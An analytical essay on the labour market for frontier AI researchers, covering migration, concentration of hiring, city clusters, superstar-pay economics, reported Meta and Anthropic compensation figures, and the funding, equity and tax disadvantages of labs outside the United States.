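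Most Indian graduates who wanted research careers have gone abroad. Nearly all the top Indian researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample had left the country, but by 2022 a fifth were staying. Stanford HAI also shows India's heavy net loss of AI authors and inventors shrinking towards 2025. If that continues, more people with the right training will be in India, but they will still need large models to work on. DeepSeek could train a largely home-grown team because it had the compute. In its policy chapter, Stanford HAI counts two state-backed AI supercomputers in all of South Asia and 85 in China. That count leaves out private clusters, which hold most of the world's capacity.

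Estimates for small, rich countries also differ widely. Stanford HAI counts about 110 top AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in Singapore, while Interface counts 694 AI professionals per 100,000. Both counts put Singapore at or near the top of the world, but Interface's is more than six times as large.

### How hiring became more concentrated

National totals show little about which employers people join. Li and colleagues studied this using about 535 million employment records. They counted a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, ranging from generative AI to robotics and hardware, and tracked moves from those jobs to other companies in each year from 2010 to 2022. They mapped these moves separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and did the same for workers leaving other jobs as a comparison.

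The Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes, is used here to measure how unevenly companies shared the hires. It is 0 if every firm hires the same number of people and close to 1 if one firm out of many hires everybody. Suppose ten firms hire 100 people, with one firm hiring 73 and the others three each. The average gap between firms, over all possible pairs including each firm paired with itself, is 12.6. Dividing this by 20, which is twice the average number of hires per firm, gives a coefficient of 0.63.

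In the three markets combined, the coefficient for AI workers rose from 0.602 in 2010 to 0.785 in 2022. The top tenth of firms made 55.8 per cent of the hires in 2010 and 73.0 per cent in 2022. The 2022 coefficient is higher than the one in the example, although the top tenth has the same share in both, because hiring was also uneven within the top tenth and among the other firms.

Hiring of AI workers has been catching up with the normal pattern and is not unusually concentrated. For other workers the coefficient stayed near 0.885 throughout, and the top tenth of firms made about 83 per cent of the hires. Some of the rise for AI workers may come from the calculation, which leaves out firms that hired nobody. In 2010, when AI jobs were rarer, many of the firms on the list probably hired just one or two people each. With numbers that small, firms can't differ much, and the differences grow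 as hiring does.

Li and colleagues also tested whether past hiring brings more hiring, a pattern network researchers call preferential attachment. In their model, a firm's chance of getting the next hire is proportional to the number of people it has already hired, raised to a power. If the power is 1, a firm with ten times as many past hires is ten times as likely to get the next one. If the power is above 1, the larger firm is more than ten times as likely and its lead grows, while a power below 1 shrinks the lead.

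The next table gives the powers they estimated and a measure of turnover. For the turnover measure, they scored each firm with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, which scores a firm highly if it takes in people from other high-scoring firms. The core is the top tenth of firms by this score.

| | United States | Europe | Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for AI workers | 1.046 | 1.035 | 1.239 |
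| Power for other workers | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.972 |
| Core firms still in the core a year later, AI workers | 72.6% | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Core firms still in the core a year later, other workers | 90.5% | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Outside firms that enter the core each year, AI workers | 3.6% | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Outside firms that enter the core each year, other workers | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

Using the exponent estimated for AI workers in the United States, a firm with ten times as many past hires as another is 11.1 times as likely to make the next hire. The figure is 9.2 for other workers and 17.3 for AI workers in Southeast Asia. The advantage in the United States and Europe is therefore modest. The model does not distinguish between two possible causes. People may join a firm because good colleagues already work there, or the firm may have attracted both early and later hires because it was always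 rich and well known.

The leading firms changed much more often in AI hiring than in other hiring. In the United States, more than a quarter of the core firms, those in the top tenth, dropped out of the core each year, compared with fewer than a tenth in the hiring of other workers. Part of this difference must be noise, since there are fewer AI workers and a firm at the edge of the top tenth can fall out of it by missing a few hires. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple headed the American ranking in 2022, and most of the turnover was probably well below them. A firm outside the American core had roughly a one-in-28 chance of entering it in any year.

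Technology companies drew AI workers from every other part of the American economy. People who left AI jobs in shops, factories, hospitals and banks went to technology firms more often than their colleagues in other jobs did. Investors seem to notice which firms gain these workers. Controlling for workforce size, assets and several other factors, Li and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's PageRank score was associated with a market value about 2.3 per cent higher the next year. The evidence that earnings rose was weaker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good prospects may attract both workers and investors, so the hiring need not have caused the increase in value.

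It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier researchers. The study covers only publicly traded companies, so it misses researchers who left Google for OpenAI or Anthropic. It also excludes Chinese companies, universities and moves between the three markets. The AI label is broad. Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central firms in the United States, and the consultancies Accenture and Capgemini lead the European list. Such firms need many people who can apply AI, but few or none who have trained a frontier model. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, before the current competition for researchers had really begun.

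### Why researchers cluster

Researchers are concentrated in a few cities as well as a few firms. AI World, which reviewed every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025, identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. In Interface's data, San Francisco has 3.34 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants, Seattle 2.81 and Amsterdam 2.46. Companies pay more for offices and staff in all of these cities than they would elsewhere in the same country.

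Colleagues are one reason to accept the cost. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the economist Enrico Moretti used American patents to follow about 110,000 inventors over several decades. Inventors produced more and better patents after moving to a city with more inventors in their field. Because Moretti compared the same people before and after a move, the result does not simply reflect better inventors choosing bigger cities. He also studied Rochester, New York, where the photography company Kodak collapsed as digital cameras spread. As the city's community of inventors shrank, those who had never worked for Kodak and worked in other fields became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors elsewhere.

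Patents are an imperfect guide to model training because labs keep their best methods secret and rarely patent them. But this secrecy may make being nearby more useful, since an outsider may hear over dinner, for example, that a popular idea failed. The drawback for employers that settle in a cluster is that their own knowledge leaks in the same way.

Access to compute also keeps researchers concentrated. A large cluster of chips serves many teams at once, and researchers who leave for a place without one can no longer test ideas at full scale. Public machines have not been enough to change this. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, yet the United States still produces far more notable models than Europe. The count ignores the size of the machines, and the private clusters that most frontier labs rely on are largely American.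 Who can use a machine and for how long also matters, because sharing one among hundreds of academic projects does not give anyone practice at a frontier training run.

The third reason is that a researcher in San Francisco who falls out with a manager, or whose start-up fails, can join another lab without moving house or taking the children out of school. At the only serious lab in a smaller city, the same person would have to move away or leave the field. A job in San Francisco is therefore safer even if the contract is identical, and staff there can credibly threaten to leave when they ask for a raise. Amsterdam's density suggests that having many AI jobs nearby is not a substitute if few of them involve training large models.

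Clusters can still move. A single employer can help a new one to form, as Microsoft probably did in Beijing. At its research lab there, Kaiming He, who had studied at Tsinghua and in Hong Kong, worked with colleagues on residual networks, a way of building very deep neural networks that nearly all generative models now use. He has since become a professor at MIT and a scientist at Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网, but Beijing's cluster has kept growing. In 2019, only 37 per cent of the top researchers who had trained in China were working or studying there. That share rose to 69 per cent as Chinese companies began to train leading models themselves, which gave graduates who stayed a choice of employers. A lab in a city without that choice has to make up for the risk, usually by paying more.

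## How pay for a few researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars

Frontier researchers can earn tens of millions of dollars a year because one good decision can change how well a lab uses billions of dollars' worth of chips. Having several labs nearby also helps a researcher ask for a raise, but it cannot explain pay this high, since plenty of nurses and plumbers have several possible employers too.

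### Why small differences in skill earn large differences in pay

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. This happens when one person's work can reach a huge market at little extra cost, as a recording can, unlike a plumber's repair. It also requires that a larger quantity of lesser work be a poor substitute for the best. Few patients, for example, would swap one excellent surgeon for two mediocre ones. When both conditions hold, someone slightly better than the rest can win most of the market.

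Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies these two conditions to AI labs. An improvement to a model reaches all its users at once, and ChatGPT has almost a billion. The argument for the second condition, that several very good researchers can't replace the best one, is that labs are short of chips. Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time, and the best researcher would choose ten that produce three useful results, while a very good one would choose ten that produce two. A second very good researcher adds little if both would have chosen the same experiments. But two people who think differently may well choose different ones, so the second condition is less certain than the first.

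Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied similar reasoning to chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). An executive who raises a firm's value by a given percentage is worth more to a larger firm, so the largest firms outbid the others for the best executives. Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise the firm's value by only 0.016 per cent, yet the best earns more than six times as much. In their main equation, pay is proportional to the cube root of the size of the executive's own firm, multiplied by the two-thirds power of the size of a typical large firm. An executive's pay therefore doubles if all firms double in size, but rises by about 26 per cent if only the executive's own firm does.

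For AI labs, this implies that pay should rise as all the leading labs' budgets rise, even if nobody gets better at the job. But size alone isn't enough, and firms also have to be willing to bid for one another's people. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks showed in 2010 that executive pay at American firms hardly rose between the 1940s and the 1970s, although the firms grew greatly.

### What a better idea is worth to a lab

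In a simple model, a lab spends B a year on compute. If a researcher's idea lets the lab do the same work with a fraction e less compute, the idea is worth up to e × B a year. If e is 2 per cent and B is $10 billion, the idea is worth up to $200 million a year.

The lab should expect much less than this. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at full size, so suppose the chance of success is one in four, which leaves $50 million. Colleagues write the software and run the tests, and they might have found part of the saving anyway. If 40 per cent of the gain depends on this one person, $20 million is left. Rivals also hear of the idea or find it themselves, and after that a lab that never hired the researcher could use it too. If this happens halfway through the year, the final figure is $10 million:

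0.02 × $10 billion × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = $10 million

The three discounts are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each. But it is close to what labs were paying. Andrew Ng, who led Google's early deep-learning team, wrote in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* (2025) that many people who train models were already earning $5 million to $10 million a year before Meta began offering more.

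With these discounts, a researcher is worth a thousandth of the compute budget. A package of $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year, would therefore take an annual budget of $75 billion to justify. Meta planned capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, though only part of that was for AI. Budgets have grown since. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share-sale documents, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. Spread over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, and the researcher in the example would be worth $80 million a year. Much of this compute will serve customers, but a method that makes a model cheaper to run saves money there as well.

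The formula gives the most a lab should pay. The actual price depends on the next-highest bidder, so if the only rival has a budget of $5 billion, an offer slightly above $5 million is enough. The value of e should also measure the gap between this researcher and the next-best recruit. If the other candidate would have saved 1.5 per cent, this researcher is worth only $2.5 million more. Nobody can measure this gap in advance. Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality, and acknowledges that the labs may misjudge how much it matters.

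The model also leaves out the training secrets that a recruit brings from another lab. Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe", according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智能涌现. Some of it leaks before anyone changes jobs, because candidates describe their teams' methods in interviews.

### The reported packages

The largest figures date from the summer of 2025, when Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs after its Llama models had fallen behind. Axios' *Zuck's AI moonshot* reported that Meta's offers could exceed $100 million in the first year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff "$100 million signing bonuses".

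People at the three companies disagree about this claim. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, 宁明亮Seerning (2026) writes that Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the offers and called them cheap compared with the value the company creates. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. These accounts are compatible if Altman used "signing bonus" loosely for a whole package, but he also had a motive to make Meta look desperate.

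The table lists the main individual pay figures, most of which come from unnamed sources or leaked documents. The article *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* collects several of them.

| Package | Reported amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's highest offers, 2025 | Up to $300 million over four years | WIRED, cited by Axios; no public contract |
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Bonuses worth $1.5 billion | Wall Street Journal, cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*; Meta disputed the description; Tulloch refused, then joined months later on unknown terms |
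| Ruoming Pang, who ran AI models at Apple | Hundreds of millions over several years | Bloomberg, cited in the same article; unconfirmed |
| Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI | $1 million salary, bonuses, and $100 million to $150 million in shares over five years | Alleged leaks, cited by Mealha; unverified |
| OpenAI's retention bonuses | Up to $1.5 million | Wall Street Journal, cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* |
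| Ordinary researchers at frontier labs | About $1 million a year | Rough estimate by Epoch AI from a pay-comparison website |

Google's counter-offers are harder to trace. The best clue is a 2024 deal in which Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot start-up Character.AI. The deal also brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to co-found the start-up (Kahn, 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*). Because the payment also covered the licence, it can't be read as Shazeer's pay alone.

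Company-wide averages have a firmer basis. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, or about $6 billion in total, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the cost at 46.2 per cent of revenue, compared with an average of about 6 per cent at 18 technology companies. OpenAI's average covers staff in every kind of job, and a few very large grants can raise it substantially.

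Pay was rising well before ChatGPT. Google's DeepMind spent about $345,000 per employee around 2014, and top pay for AI engineers reached about $500,000 by 2017. Economists linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to two decades of US Census earnings records, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The top 1 per cent in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million by the end of the period, in 2015 dollars. Pay for the top academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap widened from about twofold to fivefold, as Rosen's reasoning would predict, because companies could apply the research to ever larger products and universities could not.

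### The market in late 2026

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 changed the market more than any single offer has. Its employees held about 1.8 billion share options, or rights to buy a share at a fixed price, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The average fixed price was $2.91 and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, so the average option was worth about $94. Staff also held more than 1.1 billion units of other share-based pay.

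Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a total of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, or almost $44 million each, but few people are near that average. Cameron relays an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early ones hold more than $100 million, which would leave nearly half the staff with less than $10 million.

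Anthropic's pay bill is small compared with this wealth because accounts generally record shares at their value on the day of the grant, and most of the staff's wealth comes from later rises in the share price. In *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates from the prospectus that the company spent about $107,000 per worker per month in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.3 million a year.

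Now that Anthropic is listed, rivals who want to hire one of its researchers have to make up for unvested shares whose price is public and very high. But researchers who can sell their vested shares can also afford to leave, whether to start a company or to stop working. According to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, staff could sell 10 per cent of their holdings on the first trading day, so they have only some of that freedom so far.

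New recruits can expect smaller gains from their equity. The closing price was 33 times the average option price, and for someone hired that day to see the same growth, Anthropic would have to be worth more than $40 trillion. The company will probably have to offer larger grants or more cash. Dario Amodei had already warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese report from August. OpenAI's staff have a reason to stay for now, because the company may list in 2027, as Parekh (2026) expects in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*.

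Investors in new companies also bid for researchers, and a researcher who can raise large sums from them has little reason to accept a modest salary. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a value of about $32 billion in 2025 without a product. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, left to found Ineffable Intelligence.

Start-ups struggle to keep people, however. Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving because of exhaustion, and two days later news came out that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on self-improving AI. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and moved to Meta that August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

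Chinese firms pay less at the top, though accounts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the highest annual packages at 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million. 智能涌现 reports that a handful of people at each company have packages above 100 million yuan. It says a large company has another 10 to 20 people on more than 10 million yuan, while ordinary researchers receive 2 million to 3 million. PhD interns in the main research areas can earn 5,000 yuan or more a day, about half their monthly pay two years earlier.

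Only about a dozen Chinese companies still pay for heavy pre-training, which should weaken the bargaining position of specialists in it. But two rich companies competing for the same people are enough to drive up pay. ByteDance's main model team lost nearly 70 specialists in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent.

### What raises pay and what holds it down

An acqui-hire can bring in a team that already works together, and it pays the start-up's investors, who might otherwise object. Buyers often license the technology or take a minority stake instead of buying the whole company, which may avoid a long merger review. Meta reportedly paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Founders who expect such a deal will want a lot of money to give up their start-up and take a job.

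When a large firm hires only some of a start-up's staff, the rest may gain nothing. In 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, but it did not hire most of the employees. A few days later another start-up bought the rest of the company. Workers who have seen this happen have reason to value start-up shares less and ask for more cash.

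Unvested shares make people expensive to hire away, especially after the share price rises. If someone's $30 million in unvested shares triples in value, a rival has to cover $90 million. Meta's offers included payments for shares that recruits would forfeit. OpenAI shortened the vesting schedule for new employees, which makes its offers more attractive but also lets people leave sooner with more of their shares.

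Matching outside offers raises pay even when nobody moves. 智能涌现 reported that colleagues at a dinner guessed a departing researcher had won a 50 per cent rise. When they learned that pay had gone from 1 million to 3 million yuan, everyone at the table reconsidered their own market value. Employers who match one offer can therefore expect more requests. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers person by person, because that would be unfair to colleagues doing similar work.

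California makes non-compete clauses void, so a researcher can leave one lab and start at its competitor the same week, as Weng's move suggests. Employers there can still sue over stolen trade secrets, and the theft can be a crime. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on Google's self-driving cars, to 18 months in prison for stealing a trade secret, though he later received a presidential pardon. Elsewhere employers can often delay a researcher's move to a competitor. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior technical staff if the employer pays compensation. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year.

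In the model above, a ban on non-competes has two opposing effects on a researcher's pay. If a rule kept the researcher's idea inside the lab for the whole year rather than half, the idea would be worth $20 million to the lab instead of $10 million. But the lab would have less need to share the gain, because rivals could not hire the researcher at once. California bans non-competes, so researchers there probably receive a larger share of a smaller gain.

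Some people refuse the money, at least at first. Besides Tulloch, several of Meta's targets hesitated because of its poor record in generative AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Axios. Cursor, which makes programming tools, holds daily meetings about a single sought-after candidate, and once bought an unusual string instrument for one who had trained as a violinist. Its head of recruiting describes this in IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), which also reports Business Insider's view that salary is the easy part.

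Refusing an offer can also be profitable. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first trading day. An employee with $10 million in shares at the earlier price would now have more than $100 million, even if new share issues had halved the stake. It is hard to say how many people turned Meta down out of loyalty to a mission and how many did so because they expected to gain more from their shares.

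### Whether the prices make sense

Ng argues that the big packages are reasonable because salaries are a small part of the cost of AI. An ordinary software start-up may spend 70 to 80 per cent of its money on salaries, while an AI lab spends most of its money on hardware and can afford to pay its few researchers very well. Axios lists 13 recruits to Meta's new group in July 2025, including Wang and the investor Nat Friedman. If all 13 had received the reported maximum of $75 million a year, they would have cost $975 million a year, about 1.4 per cent of Meta's planned capital spending.

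This shows that Meta could afford the researchers, not that they were worth the money. Ng's better argument is that the group has to improve Meta's use of its hardware only slightly to pay for itself. Whether 13 people hired at once could do that depends on how much their ideas overlap. Epoch AI cites a model of AI research in which each additional researcher of the same quality adds sharply less, because everyone is drawing on the same pool of undiscovered ideas.

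Bidding itself can push the price too high. In 1971, three oil engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described this problem in auctions for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. The winner was often the company that had most overestimated the oil, an effect now known as the winner's curse. Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million to each of five labs, but each lab's estimate is off by a random amount of up to $20 million either way. If they bid until one lab is left, the price will be the second-highest estimate, which averages about $57 million. With ten labs, it averages almost $63 million.

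Careful bidders lower their offers to allow for the risk of overpaying, and the risk is smaller if the researcher is worth more to one firm than to the others. Meta could argue this, since it was behind and needed better results from its vast spending. But a researcher's present employer usually knows their work best, so a firm that wins easily should worry that it has bid too much. Apple declined to match Meta's offer to Pang. Altman told his staff that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's best people and "had to go quite far down their list". He was not a neutral judge, but the risk he described is real.

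Executives may also have bid more because they enjoy winning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, visited recruits at home, sometimes with homemade soup, and OpenAI later began delivering soup too. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane" while his own company, xAI, hired more than a dozen people from Meta. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so investors who thought the offers foolish could do little except sell their shares. These are reasons to suspect that rivalry raised pay, but a chief executive would also pursue recruits eagerly if they were worth the money.

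Another explanation is that firms pay to avoid a loss. A lab bids according to how much it would lose if a competitor had the researcher. Each bid can make sense for the firm making it, even though the firms together spend billions moving the same people around. A move adds to the total research done only if the researcher gets more compute or better colleagues in the new job. The price also depends on how much cash the buyers have. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026, over 70 per cent more than in 2025. If they cut back, the pay model predicts that the value of a top researcher will fall with their budgets, however good the researcher is.

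Investors seem to believe that individual researchers matter. In June 2026, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for work on predicting protein shapes, left for Anthropic. Kahn reports that the news sent Google's shares down by more than 5 per cent the following Monday. Google is worth trillions of dollars, so the fall was far larger than the most anyone has paid for a researcher. But investors may have taken the departures as a sign of wider trouble, and stock markets around the world were falling that week for other reasons.

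### What became of the expensive teams

Meta's recruits produced several models that the company released in the summer of 2026, and in September it announced Muse, a family of open models and an assistant. The next day, Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, cited one unnamed person in reporting that Tulloch was leaving and had delayed his departure until the launch. Kabir describes a researcher, evidently Tulloch, who left after a year despite a package worth more than $1 billion. That package may well be the offer he had refused. In any case, someone who leaves after a year collects only part of a package that vests over several years, so Meta probably paid much less than the headline figure and got only part of the work it had hired him to do.

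Wang was still running Meta's AI efforts in August 2026, and the company was still hiring well-known people. But Meta as a whole hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 in a year of the industry's most expensive recruiting, according to figures quoted by 宁明亮Seerning. The departures may include lay-offs, since Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in late 2025, and many people with that title never worked on frontier models.

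Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent on the same measure. Its researchers had a median tenure of only 0.8 years, mostly because of this growth rather than departures. When a team grows from 100 to 250, at least 60 per cent of its members are new. Anthropic's success shows that a lab can recruit without cash offers like Meta's, but its shares rose twentyfold in under two years, which few employers can match.

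Other deals of this kind have also been short-lived. Google got less than two years of Shazeer's work after the Character.AI payment, although it kept its licence to the technology. Meta hired the founders and other staff of the AI safety start-up Virtue AI in late June 2026 and let them go about three months later. A Meta spokesman said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). He blamed a clash of working styles, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026).

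These cases don't show what a cheaper team would have achieved with the same chips, and failures get more news coverage than researchers who stay and do good work. Still, the cases suggest that an employer should expect a star recruit to stay one or two years and set the pay accordingly. In the example above, a researcher worth $10 million a year who stays for two years is worth $20 million to the lab, even if the contract was for four years.

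## Why firms in most countries cannot match the pay

Most firms would lose money if they matched a frontier lab's offer, because they spend much less on compute and a researcher's ideas would save them less. In the pay model described earlier, an idea that saves 2 per cent of compute is worth up to $200 million a year to a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute. For a firm that spends €50 million, the same idea is worth up to €1 million. After the discounts for ideas that fail, help from colleagues and leaks to rivals, a twentieth of that is left, or €50,000 a year, which is less than many software engineers in Paris earn.

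Frontier labs can therefore outbid the firm even when it values the researcher correctly. The firm's offer normally does not affect the researcher's pay, because the next-highest bidder is another frontier lab. With the same discounts, a firm needs a compute budget of about €1 billion a year before a researcher is worth €1 million to it, which is about what ordinary researchers at frontier labs earn by Epoch AI's rough estimate.

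The model may understate the value of experienced people at small firms, though. A team that has never made a large training run can easily ruin one. Suppose a veteran would certainly prevent a failure that wastes a fifth of the €50 million. That person is worth €10 million in the first year, so the firm has good reason to stretch its budget for one such recruit. It has much less reason to hire a second, because the first would already prevent most of the failures. And a lab with $80 billion a year to spend on compute could still offer the veteran several times as much.

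### Cash and access to capital

Investors can close part of the gap by paying for a larger compute budget, but they have put most of their money into American firms. *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (Lang, Zhukov and colleagues, 2025), a Boston Consulting Group study, found that leading American developers raised more than $59 billion in the year to May 2025. That was over 23 times the combined total for Zhipu AI in China, Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France, the three largest developers elsewhere.

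Anthropic raised about twice as much as all those American developers when it listed in November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, and raised another $26 billion in a private sale alongside the listing (Anthropic, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company already had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. Interest of 4 per cent on that money would exceed $5 billion a year. Mistral's €3 billion round in September was smaller than that, though Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes it as the largest equity round by any European technology company.

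The next table compares Anthropic with three developers elsewhere. The figures for Cohere and Upstage, the South Korean maker of the Solar models, come from 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] 앤트로픽에 돈 몰리는데…IPO 앞둔 업스테이지, 자금 확보 '고심'*. The last row gives the stake each company would have to give up, at approximate exchange rates, to match a $300 million package like those Meta reportedly offered some researchers in 2025.

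| | Anthropic | Mistral | Cohere | Upstage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest fundraising | $119.5 billion | €3 billion | Up to C$7 billion, not yet complete | ₩180 billion in April 2026, with another ₩200 billion sought |
| Value of the company | $1.27 trillion | Over €21 billion | Up to C$35.7 billion | About ₩2 trillion |
| Stake worth $300 million | 0.02% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 22% |

South Korea does not lack capital. Samsung Electronics led Mistral's funding round in the same month that Upstage was reportedly seeking about 4 per cent as much as Mistral raised. 장 explains that Korean venture funds are small and can put only limited amounts into one company. Upstage has raised money abroad, and Edaily's *업스테이지, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…‘솔라’ 글로벌 공략 확대* (2026) reports that the company expects Nvidia to invest, as Amazon and the chip maker AMD have. But 장 cites an analyst at the data company PitchBook who expects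 Anthropic's listing to draw money towards a few world leaders and make fundraising harder for small Asian labs.

Investors will pay far more for researchers in San Francisco than elsewhere. A lab there with about two dozen staff and no product raised $1 billion in nine months at a valuation of $6 billion (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*). That is more than four times the valuation of Upstage, which sells products.

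### Shares that staff can sell

Frontier labs pay their best people largely in shares, so a company's value matters as much as its cash. Four share packages worth $300 million each would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's equity but most of Upstage's.

Anthropic's unvested shares also make its staff expensive to hire away. When the company listed, employees held just over a billion unvested restricted share units, which become shares if the holder stays long enough (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). At the listing price they were worth $85 billion, about three and a half times the value of Mistral. The average is $16 million per employee, though most probably hold less and a few hold far more.

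One advantage smaller companies have is that their shares have more room to rise. Mistral's shares would grow tenfold if the company reached a valuation of about $240 billion, while Anthropic would have to reach almost $13 trillion for the same gain. Recruits everywhere can see from the fortunes of Anthropic's early staff how much an early stake may come to be worth. A researcher who believes in Mistral's prospects could reasonably accept a smaller share grant there.

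But that researcher would be taking a large risk and might wait years for a chance to sell the shares. Upstage plans to list but has not chosen a market or a date. In June a dispute over a former presidential secretary's shareholding raised new questions about its value (Jun, 2026, *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy*). Candidates who can't tell what the shares are worth will want more of them, or more cash.

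### The size of the home market

A better model also brings in customers, and this too is worth more to a firm that already has many. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If a researcher's work raised sales by 2 per cent, it would bring in $340 million a quarter. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that revenue was running at more than $400 million a year. The same 2 per cent rise would bring Mistral about $2 million a quarter.

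Rich customers at home help explain the difference. Half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that almost 2,000 customers pay it at least $1 million. Mistral has more than 125 global enterprises as customers. European firms also face different rules in each country. In November 2026, 59 people from science, technology and business, including the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and DeepL, signed a letter asking the EU to let a company incorporate once and follow one set of rules everywhere (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution', 59 tech leaders warn*).

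Software crosses borders easily, so a small home market need not limit a firm's sales. The bigger difficulty is that the firm must compete with foreign firms in its home market. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already have customers in most countries. Mistral competes by selling to organisations, such as Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, that do not want to depend on American suppliers. It is uncertain how much those customers will pay for independence if Mistral's models are weaker.

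### Tax on share options

Tax can reduce the value of a share option, and it is sometimes due before the holder can sell the shares. Suppose an engineer at an unlisted company can buy shares now worth €1 million for €10,000. If the country taxes the gain as income at 45 per cent when the engineer buys the shares, the bill is €445,500. The engineer may be unable to sell any shares to pay it, and the company may fail a year later. If the country instead taxes the gain at 30 per cent when the engineer sells the shares for €1 million, the bill is €297,000, and the engineer has the cash to pay it.

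Several European countries have moved towards the gentler treatment, usually only for small or young companies. Germany has let staff at such firms postpone the tax since 2021. Britain's Enterprise Management Incentives scheme mostly charges capital gains tax instead of the higher income tax. But it caps each employee's options at £250,000, valued when granted, and excludes companies with more than £120 million in assets. A start-up that has raised enough to train a large model has probably outgrown it. The rules also vary between countries, and the signatories of the November letter want every EU state to treat employee options the same way.

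Anthropic's staff have the advantage of being able to sell shares to cover their tax bills. American tax rates are not especially low. Restricted share units normally count as income when they vest, and the top federal and Californian rates together exceed 50 per cent. Exercising all of the staff's options at Anthropic would cost about $5.2 billion before tax, or roughly $1 million per employee, which few people could pay if they were unable to sell shares.

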